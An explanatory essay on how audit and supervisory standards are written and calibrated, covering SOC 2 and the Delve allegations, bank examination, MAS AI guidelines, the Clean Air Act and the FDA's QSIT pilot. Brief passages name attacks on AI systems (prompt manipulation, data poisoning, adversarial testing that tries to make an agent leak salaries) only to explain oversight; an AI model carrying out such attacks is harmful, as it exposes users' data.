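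The auditor has to agree that each control is suitable, so a competent auditor should object if Dogwood gave itself sixty days. But the criterion doesn't specify a limit between one hour and sixty days, so two auditors could choose different limits, and Dogwood is free to hire the more lenient one.

The AICPA has tried to give auditors more guidance. In 2022 it revised the points of focus but left the criteria themselves unchanged, as EY (2022) pointed out. Wolf & Company, an accounting firm, calls the revisions "new control requirements" in *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, though strictly they are not, and lists immediate restriction of access for departing remote staff among them. An auditor who follows Wolf & Company's reading would probably challenge Dogwood's five days, while one who follows Baker Tilly's might not.

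### When software supplies the evidence

A careful SOC 2 examination is slow and expensive, and many young companies need a report before a large customer will sign a contract. Software companies built compliance platforms to meet this demand. These platforms connect to a company's cloud accounts and personnel system, read their settings, store the results for the auditor and supply template policies. Secureframe, which sells such a platform, offers to help companies become compliant "in weeks, not months".

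Software can improve the evidence by checking all 60 of Dogwood's leavers every day, where an auditor would sample 25 once a year. But if a company adopts a template policy only to get through an examination, its records show how the software vendor thought a company should look on paper, and no longer how the company works.

In March 2026 a group of anonymous customers accused one platform, Delve, of going much further. According to *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), the platform gave every client the same ten risks for its risk assessment, along with ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place. It also let clients publish a page listing their security measures before they had done any work. The group alleged that Delve wrote auditors' conclusions in advance and that audit firms signed them.

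The most quoted figure comes from a leaked spreadsheet with links to 494 SOC 2 reports. According to *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026), the group said that 493 of them were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* gives this as 99.8%, which is the share of reports that matched a template, not the share of text they had in common.

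Delve denies the allegations and, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. The startup accelerator Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, has since "parted ways" with it, as Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator* reports. Analytics Drift found no formal regulatory action as of 4 April, and in late May Chio still described the claims as unproven. Chio runs a company that sells vendor-risk software, and the accusers are anonymous, so neither is a neutral source.

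Delve's explanation could account for much of the similarity between reports. SOC 2 reports follow a prescribed structure, auditors use standard wording for their opinions, and small software companies on the same cloud service have similar controls. If someone wrote conclusions before seeing any evidence, the explanation would not account for that.

Even without a finding of fraud, the accusers' account raises concerns about both seller and buyer. They say that Delve lowered its price from $15,000 to $6,000 and offered to include a second certification and 200 hours of penetration testing, in which hired hackers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Even if the full $6,000 had gone to the testing, it would have paid only $30 an hour. The accusers also admit that their own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, because nobody had time to rewrite them. A buyer who wants the report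 more than the security behind it is unlikely to complain about an easy examination.

The AICPA's journal had warned in February, before the accusations appeared, that promises of "fast and easy" reports threatened the credibility of SOC examinations. In May the AICPA issued new guidance for peer reviewers, the accountants who check other accounting firms' work. Peer review is the main safeguard for SOC 2 work, since the public board that inspects the auditors of listed companies does not inspect it.

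Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes guidance under which reviewers should find out how a firm uses compliance platforms, whether its timetables are plausible and whether it fits each examination to the client. One file is often not enough to tell, so if the risk looks high, a reviewer may compare several examinations, often about five, led by different partners. The work is "nonconforming" if the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm has not responded to each client's own risks. The firm may then have to change its quality management or let an outsider review its finished work. Since 1 June, AICPA staff have also been supposed to identify the reviews due at firms that do SOC 2 work and contact the lead reviewers early.

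Comparing files is a sensible way to catch copying, because each copied report can look good by itself. An AI supervisor could compare developers' risk assessments in the same way. But a reviewer who compared Dogwood's report with Elm's would find different controls and different results, all of them genuine, and would have no reason to object to the five days.

### Extending SOC 2 to AI

Accountants now want to apply the same approach to AI. In October 2026 the AICPA proposed new Trust Services Criteria, with points of focus that include AI governance, model monitoring and training data management. They also include prompt manipulation, in which an attacker uses text input to make a model misbehave, and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a model's training data. Comments close on 15 January 2027, and the new edition, if approved, would apply to engagements starting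 on or after 31 December 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The AICPA has also proposed changes to the criteria for the system description (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

The draft cuts the number of criteria from 61 to 50. Fitzgerald cites a count of 17 criteria with AI language under them, all of it in the points of focus. An AI company could therefore get an unqualified opinion without a specific control against data poisoning if its auditor thought the company met the broader criterion. The AICPA is still working on guidance for applying the criteria to AI. Until that exists, auditors will have little to compare a company's AI controls with except what other companies do.

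Some of the changes do make the criteria more demanding. Change management, which covers how a company authorises, tests and approves changes to its systems, goes from one criterion to three. That could matter for a company that replaces the model inside its product every few months. Availability gains a criterion on testing recovery after a failure. The slow pace of revision is less encouraging. If the new edition takes effect as planned, the 2017 criteria will have lasted about ten years, with one revision of the guidance in between.

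The AICPA's other route is a partnership with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). On 19 October it announced a joint assurance certification. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the two describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. (Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as answering customers or editing code.) The certification combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The Journal of Accountancy describes it as a pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

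Unlike SOC 2, AIUC-1 has testers attack the product itself. If Dogwood had an agent that answered questions about payslips, a SOC 2 auditor would examine whether Dogwood's controls over the agent worked as described. AIUC-1 testers would try to make the agent reveal somebody else's salary. Certification involves thousands of these hostile scenarios, drawn from real incidents, and testers repeat the work at least quarterly, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). Sensiba, an accredited auditor, says the standard is also updated quarterly. At that rate, there would be about forty opportunities to tighten the standard in the time that the AICPA's 2017 criteria will have been in place.

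Different people also help set the criteria. When Schellman (2026) became the first accredited auditor in February, it credited the standard to a consortium of more than 60 corporate security leaders. By the time KPMG had one of its own agents certified, the consortium had grown to more than 250. Many of these people buy AI products for large companies and would suffer if the products failed, so they have more reason than the sellers to want a demanding standard. The roles still overlap, since KPMG sells audits and is now both a certified company and a member of the consortium.

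AIUC also has mixed incentives because it both certifies AI agents and sells insurance for them. An insurer that has to pay for failures has a good reason to test properly, but it also has a reason to keep certification attractive to customers, and it may care less about harms its policies don't cover.

Quarterly testing leaves gaps too. If Dogwood changed the underlying model the day after a test, the agent could run for three months on a certificate based on tests of the old model. Requiring a new test after every model change would fix this, at some cost. A certificate also covers only the product the testers attacked. KPMG's is for a single internal tool that interviews its staff, and a KPMG executive told CFO Dive that certification "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks". Neither the tests nor the certificate shows whether the developer of the underlying model has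 its gravest risks under control.

### How much freedom to leave firms

Flexible criteria have advantages. A payroll company with twenty staff and a cloud provider with a hundred thousand can both use the Trust Services Criteria, which would be impossible if the AICPA prescribed every procedure. The draft for 2027 replaces "board of directors" with "those charged with governance", to suit startups that have no formal board. Firms can also adopt flexible criteria quickly, because most already do something that meets them. A commenter told the California Privacy Protection Agency that the accountants' standards come from a transparent public process and require independence "in both fact and appearance". SOC 2 has at least made many companies write down who may see customers' data and let an outsider check.

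Critics think the market has weakened these advantages. In *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026), a press release from the security company RISCPoint, Jake Nix compares today's SOC 2 business with the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. The comparison is dramatic, and RISCPoint has its own services to sell, but the incentive it describes is real. The examined company pays and can shop around for an auditor, and its customers often check only whether a report exists.

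Chio proposes that customers ask whether a supplier actually does what its SOC 2 report claims. That would catch invented minutes and fake tests, but not the problem at Dogwood, which does exactly what its report claims and leaves former employees with access to payroll data for most of a week. Better peer review would miss this too. Those who check auditors can deal with false evidence, but even an honest auditor can't fix criteria that demand too little, so the people who write the criteria have to. The same will be true when auditors check a frontier developer against its own framework.

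The criteria need only specify the result, not the method. The AICPA could require companies to close departing employees' accounts within 24 hours and to report the longest delay. Dogwood would fail until it changed its procedure, which it could do without buying Elm's software. Elm would pass despite its one slow case, and would have no reason to loosen its own target. Where nobody can yet justify a specific number, the criteria could at least require companies to publish their own, so that customers could compare five days with one hour.

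The deadline for removing a departing employee's access should depend on what a firm is protecting, which is one reason to be careful when applying SOC 2 to AI developers. At a payroll company, 24 hours may be tolerable. But a departing engineer at a frontier developer might have access to model weights, and a one-terabyte file, about the size of a large model, takes a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit per second. If auditors applied the 24-hour deadline they had come to accept at payroll companies, the engineer would have time to copy the file ten times.

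## Setting the level: bank examination manuals and the choice between ordinary and best practice

Drafters of an audit criterion have to set its level, meaning how demanding it is. For example, they could require firms to close a former employee's account within one hour, one day or five days, and each deadline would be equally easy to audit. They can base the level on what the average firm does, what the best firms do, or the harm they want to prevent. US bank examiners have long compared banks with the average, and the 2008 crisis showed that the average can shift a great deal.

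### How examiners grade a bank

A booklet in the Comptroller's Handbook, the OCC's handbook for examiners, usually explains one banking activity and its risks, then lists procedures, such as sampling loans, reading the files and judging whether the bank's policies are adequate for its size. The procedures are fairly exact about what to check but often vaguer about how good a bank has to be, because words like "adequate" and "appropriate" leave that judgment to the examiner.

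Examiners sum up their findings in a rating. In 1979 the federal banking agencies adopted a common system, CAMEL, named after its five components: capital, asset quality (mostly whether borrowers will repay), management, earnings and liquidity (whether the bank can meet withdrawals). In 1997 they added sensitivity to market risk, which made it CAMELS. Examiners grade each component, and the bank as a whole, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The overall grade isn't an average, so an examiner can let bad management outweigh good earnings. The ratings are confidential, but a poor one can lead to more frequent examinations, higher deposit insurance premiums and limits on the bank's expansion.

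The grades are defined by how sound a bank is, not by how it ranks against other banks. A 1 is for a bank that is sound in every respect, and a 5 is for one that will probably fail, so every bank in the country could in principle get a 1. But an examiner deciding whether a bank has set aside enough for bad loans needs something to compare its figure with, and other banks' figures are the easiest to find.

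The agencies publish those figures every quarter in the Uniform Bank Performance Report. The report turns the accounts each bank files into ratios, such as loan losses as a share of all loans. It lists each ratio with the average for a peer group of similar banks and the bank's percentile in that group. A bank at the 90th percentile for loan losses has a higher loss rate than about 90% of its peers.

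Percentiles help examiners find outliers. If a bank's lending is growing three times as fast as its peers', an examiner should probably find out why. But a percentile shows only how a bank compares with its peers, so a bank in the middle of a reckless group looks normal.

### When all the peers weaken

Suppose a bank called Fir holds construction loans equal to 150% of its capital, the money that absorbs a bank's losses. Construction loans are risky because a half-finished building is hard to sell. Most of Fir's peers hold about 50%. Fir is at the 95th percentile, so its examiner asks questions. Over the next three years, a property boom leads the peers to lend more, until half of them are above 150% and Fir is at the 50th percentile. Fir's loans are as risky as before, or riskier if property prices have become inflated, but its ranking no longer gives the examiner a reason to ask about them.

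Construction lending boomed at US banks in the mid-2000s, which raised the peer averages, and banks' ratings stayed good almost until the crash. At the end of 2006, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, counted 50 "problem" institutions, those with an overall rating of 4 or 5, out of about 8,700. From 2008 to 2012, 465 insured institutions failed, so at least 415 had not been on the 2006 list. Some of those may have been sound in 2006 and weakened later.

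Washington Mutual's rating is harder to excuse. The bank failed in September 2008 with about $307 billion in assets, making it the largest bank failure in US history. Its supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, had given it an overall rating of 2 for years and lowered the rating only in 2008. The inspectors general of the Treasury and the FDIC, who reviewed the failure in 2010, found that examiners had repeatedly criticised the bank's lending standards and risk management. But the bank was making money and borrowers were still paying, so the examiners thought a lower rating would be hard to justify.

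That finding concerns profits more than peer tables, and it doesn't prove that examiners rated banks relative to their peers. But in a boom nearly every bank is profitable and nearly every borrower pays, so comparing Washington Mutual with its peers would have done little to correct the mistake.

Examiners may not have become more lenient either. Bassett, Lee and Spiller (2012), in *Estimating Changes in Supervisory Standards and Their Economic Effects*, tested whether the standards behind CAMELS ratings had changed over two decades and found only small variation. If they are right, examiners before the crisis were about as strict as usual, but the figures they relied on had become misleading. In that case, giving examiners a better benchmark for comparing banks would have helped more than telling them to be tougher.

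The agencies did try comparing banks with fixed thresholds, which stayed the same however many banks crossed them. In December 2006 they told banks to expect closer review if their construction loans exceeded 100% of capital, or if their total commercial property loans exceeded 300% of capital and had grown by half in three years. *An Analysis of the Impact of the Commercial Real Estate Concentration Guidance*, by Friend, Glenos and Nichols (2013) of the OCC and the Federal Reserve, found that 23% of the banks over both thresholds in 2006 failed during the downturn, compared with 0.5% of those over neither.

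The fixed thresholds identified the dangerous banks very well, but they came late, and the agencies stressed that they weren't limits, so a bank could cross both and keep lending. A fixed threshold also helps only with the risk its drafters had in mind. One for construction loans would not have helped at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds.

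### How banks' habits with models became guidance

Banks also use models, meaning formulas and programs that turn data into estimates. A model might estimate the chance that a borrower will default, the price of a bond or, at some large banks, how much the bank could lose in the markets. A bank can lose a lot of money if a model is wrong or if staff use it for something it wasn't built for.

In May 2000 the OCC issued Bulletin 2000-16, which set out what it expected of banks that checked, or "validated", their models. For example, the checker should be independent of the builder, and the bank should document the model. In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve expanded this into guidance known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, which also covered how banks build, use and govern models.

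The guidance states, "Many of the activities described in this document are common industry practice," and in the next sentence tells all banks to make sure that their own policies are consistent with it. Ordinary practice usually becomes the standard in this way. Banks that already worked this way had little to change, while the rest had to catch up, which is a gain if the common practice is good.

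SR 11-7 was only guidance, but some people read it as more demanding than it was. It asked banks to review each model at least once a year to see whether the model was working and whether earlier checks were still sufficient, which is much less work than a full validation. The OCC eventually told small community banks that they did not need to validate their models every year, and that examiners would not criticise them for validating less often if their approach suited their risks. According to *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*, the clarification corrected earlier misinterpretations and was the first step in a broader review.

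The broader review led the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC to replace SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 with new guidance, which they expect to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also withdrew the examiners' manual on model risk, a booklet in the Comptroller's Handbook, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes.

The change in level is clearest in the wording on model inventories, the lists that banks keep of their models. In 2011 the agencies turned a description of what banks did into an expectation when SR 11-7 said that banks "should maintain" this information. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) returns to description, saying only that "it is common industry practice" to do so.

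The new text also loosens the wording on independence. Under SR 11-7, the people who validated a model were generally supposed to have no part in building or using it and no stake in the result. The new text still calls for objective experts with "sufficient independence", but adds that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its staff. A rigorous reviewer who works for the model's builder may do better than a careless one in another department. But an examiner can check an organisation chart much more quickly than they can judge rigour.

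A bank that departs from the new guidance will not face supervisory criticism for it, but the agencies can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. Under the classic definition, which a federal regulator gave Congress in 1966, an unsafe or unsound practice is one that departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and threatens abnormal loss. An examiner who relies on that definition again has to ask what prudent bankers normally do. In August 2026 the OCC (2026) and the FDIC issued a joint rule with their own definition. They also changed when examiners may issue "matters requiring attention", the notices that tell a bank to fix a problem.

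There is a decent case for the looser text, since a bank with a dozen simple models doesn't need the same procedures as one with thousands, and the agencies had fifteen years of experience and industry feedback. The new text may be useful advice, but it sets no enforceable standard that a bank could fail, so an auditor couldn't apply it as a criterion.

It also leaves out generative AI and AI agents because both are new and changing quickly. The OCC (2026) published a separate framework for examiners in the autumn to cover them. The framework has sixteen components, from permitted uses to internal audit. It refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", the US administration's term. Newsroom America reported on 4 November that the framework is a resource for examiners and does not set new expectations for banks.

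The framework sensibly allows examiners to judge an AI system by what could happen if it fails, how much it can do on its own and how closely people watch it, regardless of its technical sophistication. A simple rule-based program that can send payments may therefore need tighter controls than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. But nearly every control in the framework is something that a bank "may" or "could" have, so examiners can tell which direction is stricter but not how strict to be.

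### What Singapore took from its banks

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, started from practice more systematically. In mid-2024 it reviewed how selected banks managed AI risks, to collect good practices and share them with the industry. It published the results that December as *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024). The paper is useful for studying levels because it indicates roughly how common each practice was, with words like "most", "some", "a few" and "one".

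In November 2025 MAS proposed guidelines for all financial institutions. According to Fintech News Singapore, they built on the review and on discussions with firms. Comparing the guidelines with the review shows which banks MAS had taken as its model.

| Subject | What the 2024 review found | What the 2025 draft proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Rating the risk of an AI system | Most banks considered its impact, its complexity and how far the bank relied on it. | Consider impact, complexity and reliance. |
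| Independent validation | One bank required it for all AI. Most others required it only for higher-risk AI. | Require it for higher-risk AI. |
| List of AI in use | Banks mostly had a formal inventory. A small number used spreadsheets. | Keep an accurate, up-to-date inventory of all AI use. |
| Oversight | A number of banks had forums that brought several departments together. | Set up a dedicated committee across departments if the institution's overall AI risk is material. |

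On validation, MAS followed the practice of most banks rather than that of the strictest one. BABL AI's *MAS Unveils Draft AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* gives credit decisions and customer advice as examples of the higher-risk uses that would need validation. Most of the banks in the review gave other AI a peer review, usually by a different team in the same unit or reporting line, so the person who checks a low-risk model may have the same boss as the person who built it.

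MAS may well have been right. Independently validating a program that forecasts demand for cash machines could take up time that validators need for a lending model. But the review describes the banks' practices without measuring whether the strictest bank caught more errors than the others. Without that comparison, no one can tell whether most banks were saving effort sensibly or checking too little.

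The review also recorded some less common, demanding practices. Some banks made developers build a simpler model and show that the complex one outperformed it. A few could use a "kill switch" to turn off AI in critical work such as trading. Drafters who look only for what most banks do will miss such practices, even inexpensive ones.

The industry objected even to parts of the draft that resembled common practice. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association with about 150 member firms in Asia's financial markets, opposed a mandatory new committee because most institutions already had suitable ones. It wanted a full inventory entry only for higher-risk AI, with a few basic details for the rest. It also argued that complexity is not a reliable measure of risk, although most of the reviewed banks used it as one. The OCC's payments example supports ASIFMA on complexity. Common practice can be too strict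 or too lax, and an industry's own objections may be the quickest way to find out.

In March 2026, while considering the responses, MAS published a toolkit on managing AI risk. A consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other industry partners helped develop it, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026). Institutions that are unsure what the guidelines require will probably check the toolkit, so these partners may influence the level more than anyone who answered the consultation.

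MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Institutions should meet the sections on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027, and the sections on life cycle controls and on the staff and skills needed a year later (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*). MAS guidelines are not law and carry no fines, but MAS can consider compliance when assessing an institution's risk, which gives them more force than the new US guidance. They also cover generative AI and agents, and MAS plans to consult again in 2027 on whether agents need additional guidance.

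### Levels above ordinary practice

Lawmakers, regulators and judges in other fields have set levels that most of an industry did not yet meet.

The US Clean Air Act sets the level by formula. For factories that emit toxic pollutants, the limit for existing plants must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12% of plants in the industry for which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has emissions data. In an industry with fewer than 30 plants, the EPA uses the average of the best five. A new plant has to match the best similar plant. The EPA can set stricter limits than these minimums after considering cost, but it can't use cost to justify looser ones.

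In an industry with 100 plants, the average of twelve sets the floor, and most of the other 88 have to improve. Some of the twelve usually do too, because they can't all be better than their own average. Existing plants get up to three years to comply, and the limit is achievable because some plants already meet it.

Congress adopted this method in 1990 because the previous one had stalled. The earlier law told the EPA to set limits that protected health with an ample margin of safety. In twenty years the agency regulated only seven toxic pollutants, partly because it was hard to say how much of a cancer-causing chemical is safe. Under the 1990 law, the EPA first requires plants to match what the best ones achieve. Within eight years, it must examine the remaining risk and tighten the limit if the public still isn't safe enough.

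Since 1962, US law has treated a drug as adulterated if its maker did not follow "current good manufacturing practice", even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets "current" to mean that a practice must exist in the industry and be feasible and valuable for drug quality, but need not be widespread. One company's better way of preventing contamination could, in principle, set the standard for all the others.

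The word "current" also lets the required level rise without a new law. Equipment that was excellent twenty years ago may fall short today. The drawback is that a manufacturer can't look up exactly when its equipment stopped being current. FDA inspectors have to make that judgement and defend it.

A court went further in 1932, in a case about two tugboats, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*. In March 1928 they were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. The owners could argue that they were following normal practice, since only one tug line on that coast regularly supplied its boats with radios and the others left that to their crews.

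Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable anyway. He wrote that common practice is usually a fair guide to what is prudent, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and an industry can never set its own test. He reasoned from the harm and the cost of preventing it. A tug with a string of barges is in serious danger in a gale, and a cheap receiver would have brought the warnings.

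The ruling doesn't give drafters a specific threshold, and judges apply it only after a loss has occurred. But under it, a firm can pass an audit against ordinary practice and still be found negligent in court, so firms that lobby for an easy audit standard get less protection from it than they may think.

### Ten developers and their testing days

These methods can give very different results from the same facts. Suppose a supervisor wants outside experts to test each new AI model before release, and asks ten developers how many days they currently allow. The answers are 0, 2, 3, 5, 8, 10, 14, 20, 30 and 60.

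The supervisor could set the minimum at the median, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, or at the mean of 15.2 days. If it followed the Clean Air Act's method for small industries, it would use the average of the best five of the ten firms. It could also require every developer to match the best one.

| Where the level comes from | Minimum days | Developers that fail | Developers that pass |
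|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 9 | 0, 2, 3, 5, 8 | 10, 14, 20, 30, 60 |
| Mean | 15.2 | 0, 2, 3, 5, 8, 10, 14 | 20, 30, 60 |
| Average of the best five | 26.8 | 0, 2, 3, 5, 8, 10, 14, 20 | 30, 60 |
| Best developer | 60 | All except the best | 60 |

All four levels come from existing practice, but the number of failures ranges from five to nine depending on the level. So a supervisor who says that the standard "reflects industry practice" tells the public almost nothing about how strict it is.

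Some of the levels also depend heavily on one firm. If the developer that tests longest cut its testing from 60 days to 30 before the survey, the mean would fall from 15.2 to 12.2, and the developer with 14 days would pass without testing any longer. The highest level would fall by half. The median wouldn't change, which makes it harder to manipulate, but it doesn't reflect how well the best developers do. Developers that expect the supervisor to average the best five have a reason to keep their testing short, or at least not to disclose it.

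The median has the same weakness as Fir's peer group. If competition led nine of the developers to halve their testing the next year, while the developer with five days kept its testing the same, the median would fall from 9 days to 5. If the supervisor recalculated the minimum every year, that developer would go from failing to passing because its competitors had cut their testing. The supervisor could avoid this by letting the minimum rise after each survey but never fall.

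How many days are enough depends on what the testers need to do, which none of the four numbers measures. Suppose the testers need 4 days to set up and learn the system, and 12 to test whether the model would help someone make a weapon. The developer then needs 5 days to fix what they find, and the testers need 3 more to check the fixes. The total is 24 days, and it would be the same whether every developer in the survey had answered 2 or 60.

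A developer can usefully challenge a figure like this. It could show that the 12 days of testing would take 6 with better software, which would lower the minimum to 18 and let the developer with 20 days pass. But the estimates can be unreliable, since testers who charge by the day may ask for too many, and in a new field there may be nobody who knows how long a thorough test takes. The count also leaves out access. Testers may learn less from 60 days with the public version of a model than from 10 days with the version that has no safeguards.

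The survey is still worth doing, because it answers the objection that led a court to strike down OSHA's chemical limits. Two of the ten developers already allow more than 24 days, which is good evidence that the others could. A supervisor who can't yet defend 24 days could follow the example of the Clean Air Act, require the best five developers' average of 26.8 days, and set a date for determining how many days the tests actually take.

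## Testing the draft at real firms: medical device inspection

A supervisor that has written its criteria and set their level still doesn't know whether inspectors can use them. Inspectors may run out of time, disagree about what a question means, or fail to identify the worst firms. In a pilot, inspectors try the draft at real firms before the supervisor adopts it, while problems are still easy to fix. The FDA piloted a new way of inspecting medical device manufacturers in 1998 and 1999, and published the results in enough detail for outsiders to judge how strong the evidence is.

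### From complaints to systems

In 1996 the FDA issued the Quality System Regulation, the medical device equivalent of good manufacturing practice for drugs. It added requirements on how firms design products and how managers oversee quality, so FDA inspectors, called investigators, needed new questions to ask. The agency also had shrinking resources and a growing number of manufacturers to visit.

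A team led by Tim Wells, an FDA official, began redesigning the inspections in late 1997, and firms helped shape the new method before it was tested on them. According to FDA's *Quality System Inspections Reengineering*, the team took advice from a group of industry representatives and quality experts, presented a proposal at a public meeting in May 1998, and changed the draft in response. It also borrowed from guidelines by the Global Harmonization Task Force (GHTF), an international group that worked on device regulation.

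The result was the Quality System Inspection Technique (QSIT). At Hazel, an invented maker of infusion pumps, an investigator working "bottom up" would start with a complaint that a pump had stopped and look for the cause. Under QSIT, the investigator works "top down", first asking how Hazel collects and analyses complaints, then reading a sample of complaint files to see whether staff follow the procedure. The handbook has flowcharts of the questions to ask and tables showing how many records to sample. It covers 38 points in four areas: management, design, production, and corrective and preventive action (how a firm finds, fixes and prevents faults). Investigators cover three other areas, including the control of materials, only through their links to these four.

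### Forty-two inspections

Between 1 October 1998 and 18 February 1999, twelve investigators trained in QSIT inspected 42 firms in the FDA's Denver, Minneapolis and Los Angeles districts. The FDA asked the districts to choose firms that varied in size and product, and they picked companies with annual sales from under $25,000 to over $50 million, most with 75 or fewer employees. One compliance officer in each district then reviewed the reports and made mock enforcement decisions.

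*Validation of FDA's New Quality System Inspection Technique* (2000), an article by Wells and two colleagues in the trade magazine MD&DI, describes the study. The inspections supplied data for a wider programme of 25 validation activities. For each activity, someone had to propose a protocol, list its strengths and weaknesses, and explain why it was among the best ways to measure the goal. In one activity, the team compared the handbook with the regulation and found small gaps, which it filled before the launch. Any supervisor could easily justify its protocols in the same way and check its own handbook against the rules.

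The activities produced very different kinds of evidence.

| Aim | How the FDA tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter inspections | Hours that investigators reported | 55.2 hours in total, against 98.6 before |
| Sharper focus | Comparison of cited deficiencies with the flowcharts | 89% of 200 deficiencies matched a step |
| No loss in finding bad firms | Classification of each inspection | "Official action indicated" in 21%, against 19% before |
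| More consistency between investigators | Comparison of the handbook with the older instructions | About 26% fewer tasks and 67% fewer references |
| Better compliance | Survey of the inspected firms | 67% of those responding expected it |
| Better products | Survey of the inspected firms | 63% of those responding expected it |
| Fewer patients harmed | No test | No result |

The time saving is the best-supported result. Total time, which includes preparation and report writing, fell by 44%. Time at the firm fell by 58%, from 67.1 hours to 28.2. The drop was 54% after the team added back the hours investigators had spent reading documents in advance.

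The size of the saving depends on the baseline, though. The FDA's time records didn't separate out hours on site, so the team had to calculate the 67.1 figure. The baseline for total time also changed. In February 1999 officials reported a preliminary average of 43 hours, against 65 to 80 for regular inspections, according to The Gray Sheet's *QSIT Validation Study Shows Promise Of New Inspection Technique* (1999). The later baseline, 98.6 hours, was for comprehensive inspections that included design. Against the earlier baseline, 55.2 hours would be a saving of only 15% to 31%.

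The 89% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Investigators who follow a flowchart will mostly find the faults it leads to. A close match therefore mainly shows that they followed the technique, and it can't reveal faults that nobody looked for.

The citations showed how strongly an inspection method affects what inspectors find. Management failings made up 57 of the 200 deficiencies, more than any other area. Under the old method, none of the ten most frequently cited deficiencies had concerned management. Investigators had started asking about management, which probably explains the change better than managers having become worse in a few months.

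The team showed that the new instructions were shorter and more definite, which probably makes inspections more consistent. The FDA could have measured consistency directly by sending two investigators to the same firm separately and comparing their reports.

### What firms and investigators thought

In the surveys, all the firms that answered said QSIT had focused on the key elements of their quality systems, and 84% said it made the inspection more efficient. Investigators were sometimes unsure after their first QSIT inspection but tended to say yes after their second or third. They may have become better at using QSIT or just more used to it.

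These answers help show whether a handbook is clear, but they are poor evidence that products will improve. The firms were predicting the effect of an inspection that had just ended, and they were giving their opinion of an agency that would inspect them again.

A separate survey avoided part of that problem by having firms mail their answers to a university. Iannucci (2001), in *Medical Device Inspection Evaluation*, analysed replies from 559 firms that the FDA had inspected between March 1999 and February 2000, a response rate of about 40%. Of those with earlier inspections to compare, 52% thought the latest one was better, 40% about the same and 8% worse. But the FDA introduced QSIT partway through that period, and firms explaining why an inspection was better mentioned QSIT 37 times and the investigator's attitude, approach or personality 61 times.

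The FDA hoped that better-focused inspections would improve compliance, leading to better products and, in turn, better public health. The pilot collected measurements of the inspections and opinions about compliance and products. It didn't test the effect on patients, and could hardly have done so in under five months, since a badly designed pump may take years to hurt anyone. The agency already receives reports of injuries and recalls, so it could still have planned a follow-up comparing firms inspected under each method over the next five years.

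### Whether the pilot could have detected a loss

A quick inspection is not useful if it misses the dangerous firms. After each inspection, the FDA puts the firm in one of three classes. "No action indicated" means the investigator found nothing objectionable. "Voluntary action indicated" means the investigator found problems not serious enough for regulatory action. "Official action indicated" means the FDA recommends regulatory action, such as a warning letter.

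In the pilot, 14 firms fell into the first class, 19 into the second and 9 into the third. The third class made up 21% of the 42 firms, slightly above the 19% for ordinary inspections in fiscal year 1998. The team took this as evidence that QSIT was at least as good at finding deficiencies.

But with a sample of only 42, the pilot could not have ruled out a sizeable loss in detection. The 95% confidence interval for nine out of 42, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, runs from about 12% to 36%. If QSIT missed one in three of the firms that the old method would have caught, the rate would fall from 19% to 12.7%, which is inside that range. At that true rate, a pilot of this size would still show a rate at least as high as the old 19% about 15% of the time.

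To find out how many inspections the FDA needed, imagine that it had assigned firms to the old and new methods at random. A standard formula gives the number of inspections for each method:

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

Here p is the rate of official action under the old method, and q is the rate under QSIT. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of reporting one that doesn't exist. For p = 0.19 and q = 0.127, n is about 520.

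| Share of bad firms that QSIT would miss, compared with the old method | Rate of official action under QSIT | Inspections needed with each method |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 9.5% | About 210 |
| A third | 12.7% | About 520 |
| A quarter | 14.3% | About 960 |
| A tenth | 17.1% | About 6,400 |

The FDA could have saved work by treating the old 19% rate as exact and inspecting firms only with QSIT. It would then have needed about 275 inspections to detect a one-third drop in that rate. But this works only if the new inspections were otherwise comparable with the old ones, and there are several reasons to doubt that they were.

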